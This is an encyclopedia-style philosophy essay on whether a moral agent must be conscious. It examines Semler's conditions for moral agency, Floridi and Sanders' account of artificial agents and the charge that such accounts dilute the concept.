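# What a moral agent must be: consciousness, moral responsibility and the charge of diluting the concept

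## What a moral agent is, and the distinctions the question depends on

In moral philosophy, a moral agent is, roughly, an entity that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Infants, rivers and hammers are not moral agents, and philosophers disagree about corporations, some animals and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many accounts of moral agency state or assume a consciousness requirement, the claim that only an entity with experiences can be a moral agent. Some philosophers reject this requirement and hold that an entity with no experiences could qualify. Their critics answer that this dilutes the concept, because it keeps the term "moral agent" but drops something that made the concept important. Who is right depends partly on what the term already meant, and philosophers have used it in several senses.

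*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes a case that shows why the label "moral agent" matters. Tommy destroys Marvin's house. We can't say whether Tommy did wrong or is to blame until we know what Tommy is. If Tommy is a gust of wind, Marvin has suffered a misfortune and may call his insurer. If Tommy is a giraffe, Marvin may want it kept behind a stronger fence and may be angry with its keeper. If Tommy is a man, Marvin can ask him why he did it, resent him for it and demand that he pay for the damage. If Tommy is a machine, many people would look for its owner or maker, and they would disagree about whether the machine itself bore any responsibility.

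Tommy causes the same damage each time, so his causal responsibility does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility with two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect may also be blameless for it, but he has the powers that make someone a candidate for moral responsibility in general, which the child lacks. A theory of moral agency concerns the child's kind of excuse, and should explain what an entity must be like for questions of praise and blame to arise about it at all.

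### Competing definitions

Vinit Haksar's entry on moral agents in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines them as those "expected to meet the demands of morality". Its section *Agents versus recipients* adds that they are accountable for at least some of their conduct, have duties and obligations, and are therefore open to praise and blame. These properties do not always occur together, as an example in another section, *Collectives and moral agency*, shows. We tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and we may punish it if punishment does some good. But we do not think it would be fair for the child to suffer in hell for what it did, as we might think it fair for Stalin. So the child is under a kind of moral expectation but is not accountable in the way Stalin is.

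Gary Watson (2013) counts as moral agents all those with a considerable ability to act "effectively and competently in moral matters". He also describes them as autonomous, meaning self-governing, and as accountable to others. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, objects that Watson does not specify whether autonomy and accountability are parts of moral agency or only requirements for competence. It also matters a good deal whether competence means acting well or only being able to, because the first reading would exclude habitual wrongdoers, who are moral agents if anyone is.

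Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) is about moral worth, the degree of praise or blame that an agent deserves for an action, and why two people can deserve different amounts for the same action. The book does not define moral agency, but Semler derives a definition from it, on which a moral agent is an entity capable of having moral worth. In one of Arpaly's cases, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he morally ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly counts Huck as praiseworthy, but anyone who took moral competence to include correct moral beliefs would rate him much lower.

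Semler's thesis identifies eight meanings of "moral agent", from having obligations to being autonomous. Brey (2014) also finds no agreed definition, but picks out three features that existing definitions tend to emphasise: the capacity to reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; other people's expectation that the agent will keep to moral standards; and responsibility for what it does.

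Some definitions of a moral agent already settle whether it must be conscious. On the Kantian view that Haksar sets out in *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998), moral agents are admirable because they can rise above their feelings by an effort of will, for the sake of the moral law. Such effort makes sense only from an internal point of view, so a moral agent must have an inner life, and robots and states don't qualify because they lack one. Haksar also describes a weaker sense of the term, Humean in spirit, in which it is enough that conduct reflects an enduring character. Two people could agree on every fact about a robot and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, only because one used the term in the Kantian sense and the other in the weaker one.

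Semler wants a definition that keeps the traditional requirements without settling the question by stipulation. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", which means roughly that the agent can both act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for what it does. This definition has three conditions.

A moral agent must be capable of action, which is more than behaviour. A man who trips and falls through a window is behaving but not acting, whereas throwing a brick through it would be an action. On minimal views of agency, anything that pursues goals can act, including bacteria and simple computer programs that learn from rewards. But moral agency requires intentional action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if it has the right kind of causal connection to mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Tommy the man swung the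 sledgehammer because he believed the house was Marvin's and wanted it gone, whereas no belief or desire caused the wind.

The entity must also be able to act for moral reasons, which are considerations that count morally for or against an action. Suppose Marvin was asleep inside. Tommy the man could have put down the sledgehammer for that reason. A snore might have startled a giraffe into stopping too, but on the usual view it could not have stopped on the grounds that crushing a sleeping man would be wrong. Philosophers use "reasons-responsiveness" for the general ability to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons are different.

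Last, the entity must be capable of bearing moral responsibility. This condition and the one about moral reasons define what "genuine" means. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), also define moral agents as possible "sources or senders of moral action", but their class is far more inclusive because they require less of a source. An entity can also meet some of the conditions without meeting the others. Semler's thesis itself allows for "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong whether or not anyone can blame them, and "responsible" moral agents, which can also be accountable.

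### Agents and patients

A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or to which they owe moral consideration for its own sake. A giraffe is a patient on many views, since a person who tortured it would wrong it, although it cannot wrong anyone. Haksar explains that for Kantians, moral agents and moral patients are the same class, because only persons belong to either. Utilitarians count every being with feelings as a patient, including many that are not agents. Semler reports that the common view now is that all humans and some animals are patients and that, of these, only some humans are also agents.

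On the common view, every moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being that can be wronged. Haksar doubts that a moral agent could fail to be a patient, except in a weak sense of agency that includes robots and corporations. Semler rightly declines to assume an answer, because if only beings with feelings can be patients, the common view implies that every moral agent has feelings. An argument for the consciousness requirement that used this view as a premise would then be assuming its conclusion.

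### Experience and access

Like "moral agent", the word "conscious" has more than one meaning. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience: there is something it is like to be in a phenomenally conscious state, such as the pain of a burned hand. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, memory and the control of action, whether or not anyone feels the state. In ordinary life the two occur together. A cook who touches a hot stove feels pain (phenomenal consciousness) and gains information that she can use to pull her hand away, warn the others and be careful tomorrow (access consciousness).

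Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, also list other senses of consciousness, including self-consciousness and creature consciousness, which is roughly being awake. The consciousness requirement is about phenomenal consciousness, so a nonconscious entity in this debate is one that lacks experience, though it might still be switched on, well informed and able to describe itself. On many accounts, sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness because it covers only experiences that feel good or bad. Seeing a square is an experience, but it need not be pleasant or unpleasant.

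Philosophers separate experience from access by imagining a zombie, a functional duplicate of a human being that has no experience. It screams and pulls its hand away from a hot stove but feels nothing. Suppose Tommy is a zombie. He went through the same planning process as the man, had the information that Marvin was inside, and can discuss what happened afterwards. Someone who thinks that the man is a moral agent and the zombie is not must attribute the difference to experience, because nothing else differs between them.

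The zombie thought experiment isolates only one factor. Philosophers dispute whether zombies are possible, and no actual machine need resemble one. The story also stipulates that the zombie has all the information a conscious person has. Shepherd and Levy point out that, according to many philosophers, one function of phenomenal consciousness is to give us access to information. If those philosophers are right, a real nonconscious entity might lack information as well as experience, and could fail to be a moral agent for that reason too.

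### Three senses of responsibility

Responsibility also comes in more than one kind. Some theories make people responsible for whatever comes from their own values. Susan Wolf had objected that these theories capture only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that there are two kinds, attributability and accountability, and that neither is superficial. Conduct is attributable to a person when it shows where that person stands on questions of value. Accountability involves people demanding certain conduct of one another and responding adversely when they do not get it. In "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011), Shoemaker argued for a third kind, answerability, which concerns the reasons a person takes to justify what she does.

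All three apply to Tommy the man, who knocked down the house over, say, a quarrel about a hedge. His neighbours call him vindictive. If the act expressed his values, and was not a spasm or an accident, it is attributable to him and they are right. He is answerable for judging that a hedge was a good enough reason to wreck a home, and his neighbours can ask him to explain that judgment, examine it and reject it. He is accountable because he ignored a demand that people are entitled to make of their neighbours, so Marvin's resentment is fitting, as are other people's reproaches and perhaps punishment. Resentment is one of what P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 paper, called the reactive attitudes, the attitudes with which people respond to one another's conduct, which also include indignation, gratitude and guilt.

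A person can be responsible in one of these three senses and not in another. Wolf's example is JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to be the same sort of sadistic tyrant and is glad to be one. His cruelty is plainly attributable to him, but Wolf thinks it may still be unfair to hold him responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that it is wrong. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, develops the point into a general theory in which attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns judgment and accountability concerns regard for others.

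Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had offered two stories about a married couple. In one, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary although she has hinted for years that she wants something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, she discovers his multiple affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker considers George merely answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith asks us to imagine that one year Martha loses patience over the carnations and shouts at him. George has done exactly what he did before, so it would be strange if he had become responsible in a new sense. For Smith, the affairs differ only in being a worse failing. Against attributability, she cites obsessive-compulsive disorder, which explains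 much of what a sufferer feels and does in her dealings with others. We do not call the sufferer a coward for being unable to leave the house, and Smith explains that this is because we do not think her answerable for it.

Smith's version of the carnations story counts against using Martha's reaction to distinguish answerability from accountability. It counts less against Watson's way of distinguishing them. On Watson's account, demands and adverse treatment raise issues of fairness that do not arise when we merely attribute an act to the person who did it. In JoJo's case, the act is his own, but it is unclear whether blaming him is fair.

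If Smith is right, a nonconscious entity only has to be able to answer for its judgments to be a morally responsible agent, whatever further treatment may suit it. If Watson and Shoemaker are right, showing that its acts are attributable to it and that it can answer for them would not be enough, because it would also have to be shown that it can be accountable. The lack of experience looks most damaging to accountability, since an accountable agent is a fitting target of sanctions, which usually hurt.

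### Having the capacity and exercising it

The claim that moral responsibility requires consciousness can mean either that only a conscious entity can be a moral agent, or that an agent must be conscious of something in each act for which it is responsible. Semler treats the first as a question about having the capacity for moral agency and the second as a question about exercising it.

Much of the literature that seems to bear on the consciousness requirement is about the exercise of moral agency. On Arpaly's reading, Huck Finn is not conscious of what makes his action right, at least not under that description. Smith thinks someone who forgets to ring a friend on the friend's birthday is blameworthy, even though she isn't thinking of the birthday or the call. Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began about 350 milliseconds before people reported an intention to move, raise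 the same sort of issue. Shepherd and Levy regard the objections to these experiments as devastating. Even taken at face value, the results concern how late a person becomes aware of one particular movement, and that person is awake and has experiences throughout.

Neil Levy disagrees with Arpaly and Smith. He holds that an agent is directly responsible for an action only if she has access to the facts that give it its moral significance. Consciousness makes information available across the mind, so that she can check a proposed action against her own values and plans. Without that check, she has much less control over the action, and it reveals less about her. Levy would therefore excuse the forgetful friend. Sleepwalkers are a harder case for him, because some have driven long distances and seem to respond to reasons on the way. He replies that they are carrying out routines they acquired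 while conscious.

Huck, the friend and the sleepwalker all have experiences, though not always while acting. Even if all three are fully responsible, that would not show that an entity that never had any experience could be. But if such an entity could act responsibly, experience would not be necessary for every responsible act. The dispute over the consciousness requirement is mainly about whether such an entity could be responsible.

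The question is also mainly about phenomenal consciousness. Most parties accept that a moral agent needs access consciousness. Semler treats this as straightforward, and Levy argues for it. Arpaly and Smith deny only that an agent must be aware of certain facts when she acts, which is compatible with her having access to many others. An entity whose information never reached its reasoning or its control of action could not respond to reasons at all. Levy's argument does not settle whether a moral agent must also feel anything, and Shepherd and Levy leave that open. They sketch two ways in which experience might matter. It might put an agent in contact with its reasons in the first place, or the way a situation strikes an agent, as cruel or as unfair, might itself be part of what we praise and blame.

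## Moral agency without a mind: Floridi and Sanders and their critics

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, first published in 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue that an entity can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a position they call "mind-less morality". Philosophers who dispute whether a moral agent must feel anything usually agree that it needs some sort of mind. Critics accuse Floridi and Sanders's account of emptying the concept more often than any other, and it does drop far more than the requirement of experience. But Floridi and Sanders had a practical reason for dropping these requirements, and a method that they hoped would keep the result from being arbitrary.

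### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think people argue fruitlessly about what counts as an agent because they describe things at different levels of detail without saying so. They define a level of abstraction as a chosen set of observables, where an observable is a feature of a system together with the values it can take. Their example is an overheard conversation about what is probably a car. A collector mentions that it has had one owner and lives in a garage, a man who tinkers with engines mentions the new paint and worn leather, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. All three can be right, but you couldn't learn from the collector's observables whether the engine was sound.

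Floridi and Sanders argue that we must assess agency at a level of abstraction at which ordinary humans count as agents. If the only observable at that level is whether something produces an effect, humans count as agents, but so do earthquakes. They therefore add three criteria.

Interactivity means that a system and its environment can act on each other. A hospital thermostat is interactive because it senses the temperature and controls a heater. A rock filmed for thirty seconds is not, although it would count as interactive if the film were long enough to show erosion.

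Autonomy means that a system can change its state without responding directly to anything outside it. A swinging pendulum is autonomous at a level of abstraction that includes only its position. The thermostat is not, because it changes only when its readings do. This is a much weaker property than the self-government that moral philosophers usually mean by autonomy.

A system is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another. The main example is Menace, a machine made of matchboxes and beads that Donald Michie described in 1961 and that learns to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, he removes the bead for each move Menace made.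 After a draw, he adds another bead of the same colour for each move, and after a win he adds three. Over many games the losing moves disappear and Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is adaptive depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches a single game sees moves but no learning. Someone who watches a tournament sees the play improve, and at that level Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who can look into the boxes finds a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this and extend it to software. A program that learns is an agent at the level of a user who has no access to its code, but not at a level that includes the code.

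### From agent to moral agent

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two entities, H and W, that we watch through a camera in a hospital. Both take in information about a patient, choose flexibly between courses of action and revise their procedures in light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine, but what we observe doesn't show which is which. They argue that if we can't tell H and W apart, we should agree that both are moral agents.

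Floridi and Sanders treat whether something is a moral agent and whether it is morally good as separate questions. For the second, they use a threshold function, which takes the values of the observables and returns another value. The agent is morally good if that value never rises above a tolerance agreed in advance. People set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgment.

One of their examples is a program that filters email. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we judge a filter by the share of each month's legitimate messages that it deletes, and set the tolerance at 0.5 per cent. In January it deletes 4 out of 1,000, or 0.4 per cent, which is within the tolerance. In February it deletes 9 out of 1,000, or 0.9 per cent, and is now a morally bad agent. In March it has learned from its user's corrections and deletes only 1 out of 1,000. The pooled figure for the three months is 14 out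 of 3,000, or about 0.47 per cent, which is within the tolerance again. But the definition requires that the value never exceed the tolerance, and the pooled figure was 0.65 per cent at the end of February, so the filter fails on that measure too. With a tolerance of 1 per cent it would have passed throughout. If one of January's four deletions was a letter about a cancer test, the verdict for January stays the same, because nobody made the importance of a message an observable.

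The filter remains a moral agent in all these cases, since the threshold only sorts good agents from bad. Floridi and Sanders also apply the threshold to Menace, though they admit the example is a little contrived. In their example, a company uses a program like Menace as the opponent in a computer game. The program behaves unethically if it still loses after it has had enough time to learn, because players would win too easily and the game might fail in the market. "Unethical" here means that a product has fallen short of a standard people set for it, which a kettle can also do. Menace, unlike a kettle, learns, but it is hard to see why learning should turn a disappointing product into a wrongdoer.

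### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, so they separate accountability from responsibility. In their sense, an agent is accountable for a morally good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. It is also responsible only if it had the right intentional states, such as beliefs and intentions. Watson uses "accountable" in a much stronger sense, for agents who are fitting targets of blame and sanction. Floridi and Sanders's sense is closer to causal responsibility, but the cause must also be interactive, autonomous and adaptive.

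Floridi and Sanders want the weaker notion because there may be no one to blame for harm done by software. Large teams write it, often with ready-made components of uncertain origin. Managers, testers and later maintainers also affect what it does, and a program that adapts may end up doing things that none of them foresaw. If we always insist on finding a guilty human, we may blame someone who did nothing wrong. They would rather identify the program as the source of the harm and deal with it directly. They list measures that parallel the sanctions we use on people: monitoring and modifying the program, disconnecting it from the network, or deleting it without a backup. They observe that antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files.

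The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation treatment machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, traced them to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Floridi and Sanders describe this kind of difficulty, but their solution does not cover this case. The Therac-25 did not learn, so it was not adaptive and would not count as an agent, though people could still withdraw and repair it. The encyclopedia also points out that difficulty in finding the right person does not mean that nobody was responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

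So we can correct something without regarding it as an agent. Floridi and Sanders come close to conceding this when they compare re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river, which nobody regards as punishing the river. They also argue that nearly all of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics could apply to artificial agents, and that its principles might form part of any such agent's specification. But a specification describes what engineers should build, and a program can satisfy "avoid harm to others" as a design requirement without having an obligation to anyone.

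### Their answers to three objections

Floridi and Sanders deny that a moral agent must mean to do what it does, calling intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition". They argue that we have no guaranteed access to anyone's intentions, so a test that relies on them rests on psychological speculation. On their view, we can observe whether something plays "the moral game", and whether it means to play matters only later, when we ask about responsibility. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still regard human beings as moral agents even if we described them as "mere zombies without goals, feelings, intelligence, knowledge or intentions".

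Floridi and Sanders's point about access proves less than they need. We find out about people's intentions from what they say, what they prepare for and how they change course when circumstances change. All of that is observable, so a level of abstraction could include it. The point about consequentialism shows that results are good or bad whatever produced them, but that is also true of an earthquake's results. Their zombies are also much emptier than the philosophical zombie, which plans, remembers and gives reasons as we do. Someone who thinks the philosophical zombie could be a moral agent does not have to say the same of a mail filter.

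Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that artificial agents are not free by arguing that such systems are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. Many philosophers accept a condition of that form for human freedom, but it presupposes that the agent chooses. Menace would have made a different move if the operator had drawn a different bead, but the bead is drawn at random, so Menace does not choose its move.

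Floridi and Sanders credit only the objection from responsibility with real strength, the objection that it is empty to call something a moral agent if it could never be responsible for anything. They answer that this reduces all moral evaluation to assigning responsibility. Parents evaluate the conduct of children who are too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, although the search is a game to the dog. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but was not responsible for it, because he had tried to avoid it.

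Floridi and Sanders are right that moral evaluation covers more than blame. But Oedipus is a poor example. He is a competent adult with an excuse, like the man whose switch sets off an explosion. His case shows that a moral agent may not be responsible for a particular act, whereas a mail filter could not be responsible for any act. The child is a better example, but parents who tell a child off usually explain that hitting hurts, and hope that this will one day be the child's own reason for not hitting, which no one hopes for the filter. Most people would deny that the dog is a moral agent, however grateful they were to it.

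Other philosophers accept that an agent can do wrong without being to blame, but their views do not make the filter a wrongdoer. Semler's deontic moral agents, for instance, must be capable of acting rightly or wrongly, which requires more than having good or bad effects. Floridi and Sanders's agents need not recognise any moral reason and, by Floridi and Sanders's own account, need not be capable of responsibility. Floridi and Sanders therefore propose different conditions for moral agency rather than showing that an entity without experience could meet the usual ones. Whether this dilutes the concept also depends on the purpose of the usual conditions.

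### Who chooses the level

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, accept that levels of abstraction are useful for particular purposes, but deny that choosing one can settle whether computers are moral agents. A level that suits one purpose may leave out what matters for another, and it becomes dangerous when it hides the people who build and run a computer system. They rely on interpretive flexibility, an idea from the sociology of technology. Different groups can interpret a new technology differently, and its meaning stays open until they settle on one. Victorians, for example, disagreed about whether the high-wheeled bicycle was a good machine or an unsafe and unseemly one. Johnson and Miller regard the debate about artificial moral agents as a similar struggle over how to understand computers that behave independently. They would settle it by describing such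 systems in ways that keep them "tethered" to the humans who create and deploy them.

This criticism gets much of its force from how Floridi and Sanders treat hidden code. They consider a level of abstraction that leaves out the code appropriate for most modern software because users have no access to the code. But users have no access because the seller withholds it. On this account, a company can make its filter an agent from its customers' point of view by keeping the code secret, and can undo this by publishing it. A company whose filter had lost thousands of people's mail would have an obvious interest in whether its customers regarded the filter as an agent.

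Floridi and Sanders have a partial answer. They hold that some levels are better than others, because we can compare how informative, coherent and explanatory they are, and that a level for moral agency must let humans qualify. This second requirement may rule out a level that shows every detail of the mechanism. If we could observe every connection in a person's brain, her learning might also look like one fixed rule applied to a very large state. So the filter's adaptiveness doesn't depend only on its mechanism being hidden. But humans also qualify at levels that include understanding a reason or justifying a decision, and the filter does not. To choose between those levels and the one Floridi and Sanders prefer, we have to know what we want to explain, which brings back the question of purpose.

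Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, answers the appeal to interpretive flexibility more sharply. He calls it a dangerous relativism and asks why anyone should worry about engineers building artificial moral agents if it is all a matter of interpretation. He cites a computerised anti-aircraft gun that went out of control during a South African army exercise in 2007, killing nine soldiers and injuring eleven. He also discusses armed robots that the US army sent to Iraq that year. In his view, we should examine their design, set clear criteria for them, find out the truth about their specifications and safety measures, and perhaps conclude that nobody should have built them.

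The answer to his question about the engineers is that people act on interpretations, and a misleading one can do harm. His examples also fit Johnson and Miller's position better than he allows. Investigators blamed the gun's behaviour on a mechanical problem combined with human negligence, and they could not have found the negligence by studying only what the gun did. Everything he recommends for the robots is a task for human beings, and inspecting the robots' specifications means leaving the level of abstraction at which they look most like agents. Still, he is right to resist the idea that convention decides everything. Societies can choose what to call a robot, but they can't make it able to recognise a reason by agreeing that it can. Johnson and Miller's argument that a description should not hide the people involved is stronger than their suggestion that there is no fact about the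 machine to discover.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, make the dispute about levels more precise by comparing a user's view of a program with its designer's. They imagine that a table controls what the program does. If the program cannot modify this table, its designer can see that it differs from a human being even when a user cannot. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They hold that a designer also remains responsible when the program can rewrite its table. Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this, since they too assign special responsibilities to the creators of artificial agents, and their notion of accountability does not excuse anyone. In practice, however, people who have found an "accountable" program may stop looking for negligent humans.

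### Moral roles without agency

Philip Brey thinks we can describe the moral importance of technology without calling it an agent. He mostly criticises a view broader than Floridi and Sanders's, one that counts even speed bumps and seat-belt warnings as moral agents, but his test for a good concept also applies to their account. The test is whether the concept draws attention to important features of things without obscuring others. He grants that talk of artificial moral agents corrects the mistaken idea that artefacts are morally neutral. A speed bump and a police officer can both make drivers slow down, so a theory that covers only the officer is incomplete.

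But the officer has reasons for stopping cars, and we can argue with her about them, whereas if we object to the speed bump, we can only redesign or remove it. We can explain what she did by her own beliefs and intentions, while the speed bump has a purpose only because designers and traffic planners gave it one. We also expect the officer to defend her conduct and to accept that others may judge it. Brey argues that if "moral agent" covers both the officer and the speed bump, the term no longer implies deliberation, intentional action or responsibility.

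Instead of the wider concept, he proposes a structural ethics, which studies whole networks of people and things. Anything that helps determine a moral outcome or shape someone's moral behaviour is a "moral factor" in the network. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. For the goal of safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, a pothole that slows cars down is an accidental positive one, and oil spilled on the road on purpose is an intentional negative one. A mail filter that deletes a letter from a hospital would be an accidental negative factor. An investigator could then ask what the programmers, the managers, the hospital and the user each contributed, and what changes to the network would prevent another loss. She could recommend those changes even if nobody was at fault, a benefit that Floridi and Sanders claimed for their own account.

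Floridi and Sanders might reply that "moral factor" is too broad, because it puts a program that learns in the same class as a pothole. It is useful to know which parts of a network can change their own behaviour, but Brey could make those parts a subclass of moral factors without weakening his account. Floridi and Sanders might also reply that nothing is lost if we call the filter an agent and reserve "responsible agent" for people. Brey considers this reply insufficient, because once a fundamental concept loses a feature, that feature becomes less central in our thinking. He supports this prediction with argument rather than evidence. Specialists who define their terms could probably keep the two kinds of agent apart. It is less certain that a jury or a newspaper would, particularly when Floridi and Sanders call the filter "accountable", a word many people use to mean responsible.

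### Sullins and Coeckelbergh

John Sullins (2006) uses a similar method but requires more of a moral agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a robot is a moral agent if it has significant autonomy, if its behaviour appears intentional at a suitable level of abstraction, and if it is in a position of responsibility. Autonomy here means only that no other agent directly controls the robot while it carries out its tasks. To be in a position of responsibility, the robot must fill a social role with duties, and must appear to understand those duties and have beliefs about them. Sullins compares such a robot to a human nurse, and argues that a robot that could do everything a nurse does and understood its place in the health care system would be a full moral agent.

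The last condition excludes the mail filter and Menace, because neither has a role that it appears to understand. It also requires something that Floridi and Sanders had left out, an understanding of one's duties, as a nurse has to know what she owes her patients. But Sullins sometimes asks for this understanding and sometimes only for the appearance of it. A robot that recited the rules on consent and then ignored a patient's refusal would soon stop appearing to understand its duty, but one that behaved well in every test might appear to understand without doing so. Sullins's conditions do not settle how much that would matter.

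Mark Coeckelbergh went further in 2009, proposing that we stop asking what goes on inside artificial agents and look at how they appear to us and perform in our dealings with them. To the extent that they appear as moral agents, we can ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to them. He observes that we have no direct access to other people's minds either, and treat them as moral agents based on how they look and behave. Floridi and Sanders let an analyst choose the observables, whereas Coeckelbergh starts from how the machine appears to the people who live or work with it.

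This describes well how people come to treat a machine as a moral agent, and it would explain why they may feel betrayed by a care robot but not by a thermostat. It is less convincing as an account of what makes something a moral agent. With other people, we take appearances as evidence of something further, and we change our minds when we learn that it is missing. An audience that watches an actor weep over a murder does not think him guilty of it. If appearance were enough, a manufacturer could make a robot a moral agent just by giving it a remorseful voice, without changing how it makes decisions.

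## What the charge of dilution means and how it can be tested

Floridi and Sanders openly replace the usual conditions for moral agency with new ones, whereas Semler's conditions remain demanding. She requires a moral agent to be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding, and she argues that an entity with no experience could meet all these conditions. An anonymous reviewer of her article objected that she might have diluted the concept without noticing, so that such an entity would still not be a genuine moral agent. The robot she imagines applies the word "wrong" correctly without ever having felt wronged, and it can work out that someone is suffering without feeling anything in response. A critic can accept that the robot does these things and still think that Semler uses "concept" and "understanding" in a weaker sense than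 usual.

### Semler's reply

Semler answers by asking where the robot falls short of her definition of a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action. If the critic thinks that only conscious intentional actions make something a genuine source, the critic must explain what is special about those actions, and may end up disqualifying much of what people do without attending to it, such as braking on a familiar road. If the critic thinks instead that the robot's concepts lack the felt part, which is their most important, the critic must explain why we need that part to have the concept of pain but not the concept of equality.

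She is more cautious about responsibility. She thinks the robot can be responsible if responsibility depends on identifying, responding to and understanding moral reasons. But she accepts that this will not persuade people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility, as Shoemaker and P. F. Strawson do, and suggests that they may even take her argument as a reason to prefer their own theories.

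A critic can answer the point about braking by requiring that an agent be capable of experience, without requiring experience in every act. The driver meets this requirement. But the critic would still have to explain what her experiences at other times contribute to her braking now.

Semler's stronger conclusion is that a robot with all these capacities would meet the standards for moral agency. Her weaker conclusion is that the burden of proof falls on defenders of the consciousness requirement, who must either explain why an entity without experience cannot "properly" meet her conditions or name a further condition that requires experience. She argues by elimination, so the strength of her argument depends on how complete her list of candidates is. The argument can show that defenders of the requirement have more to explain, but it can't show that they will be unable to explain it.

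### Three different complaints

People who say that an account dilutes moral agency may mean that it drops a condition, lowers the standard for meeting one, or changes what the concept is for. Driving licences could change in the same three ways. If a licensing office abolished the eyesight test, it would drop a condition. If it kept the test but let candidates read the number plate from two metres away, it would lower the standard. If people came to use licences mainly to prove their age, and the office started giving them to anyone over eighteen who asked, the licence would have a different purpose. The card would look the same in each case, but a car-hire firm should not rely on it as before.

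Floridi and Sanders drop a condition when they say that a moral agent needs no mental states. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020), a review of the debate about machines, quotes an example of a lowered standard from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. They hold that a machine can do the morally correct thing, and that it can justify what it does if it can cite an acceptable ethical principle that it is following. We expect moral agents to be able to justify themselves, but a pupil who copies a rule from the board can also cite an acceptable principle, and we would not yet say that he could defend it. A change of purpose is easiest to see in engineering. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen want to build systems that behave as if they were moral agents. They use "artificial moral agent" as the name of a design goal, which an engineer can reach without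 settling whether anyone could blame the system.

The charge of dilution can mean that a condition has been dropped or that a standard has been lowered, and each complaint needs its own support. Dropping a condition does harm only if the condition served a purpose. Early motorists had to start their engines with a crank, but nobody thinks driving licences lost their value when drivers no longer needed to know how. To show that someone has lowered a standard, critics have to say what the standard was, and they may be tempted to describe one that people do not meet either. Semler makes this reply to Wallach and Shannon Vallor, who ask that a moral agent have a rich, embodied understanding of moral life as a whole. She suspects that most humans do not understand it that well.

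A change of purpose is harder to detect, because checking the conditions one at a time won't reveal it. Semler's challenge doesn't allow for it, since her critics may object only that the robot does not properly meet her conditions, which is a complaint about a lowered standard, or that she has left one out. But even if the robot met every condition in full, calling it a moral agent might no longer tell us what we used to want to know.

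### Separatist, revisionist and accommodating accounts

Semler's thesis sorts accounts of artificial moral agency by how they relate to the older concept. Separatist accounts, such as Wallach and Allen's and James Moor's, treat artificial moral agency as distinct from moral agency. Moor distinguishes four types of "ethical agent", of which only the "full" ethical agent resembles what philosophers mean, and he advises engineers not to aim for that type. Revisionist accounts change the criteria so that machines can qualify. Semler includes Floridi and Sanders, Coeckelbergh, and Miller and Larson in this group. Miller and Larson place human moral agents and speed bumps at opposite ends of one continuum. Accommodating accounts apply the traditional criteria to machines. Christian List argues that suitably organised AI systems could meet them, while Carissa Véliz argues that AI systems can't because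 they are not sentient.

The complaint about purpose applies best to separatist accounts. These accounts do no harm as long as everyone remembers that the word has a special sense. Semler warns that people forget this, and then talk past one another or credit a system with more than it has. A hospital that bought an "artificial moral agent" might think it had bought something that could be held responsible for its mistakes. The simplest fix is to use a different word, and Semler cites a proposal to speak of "AI automated performance" instead of AI agency.

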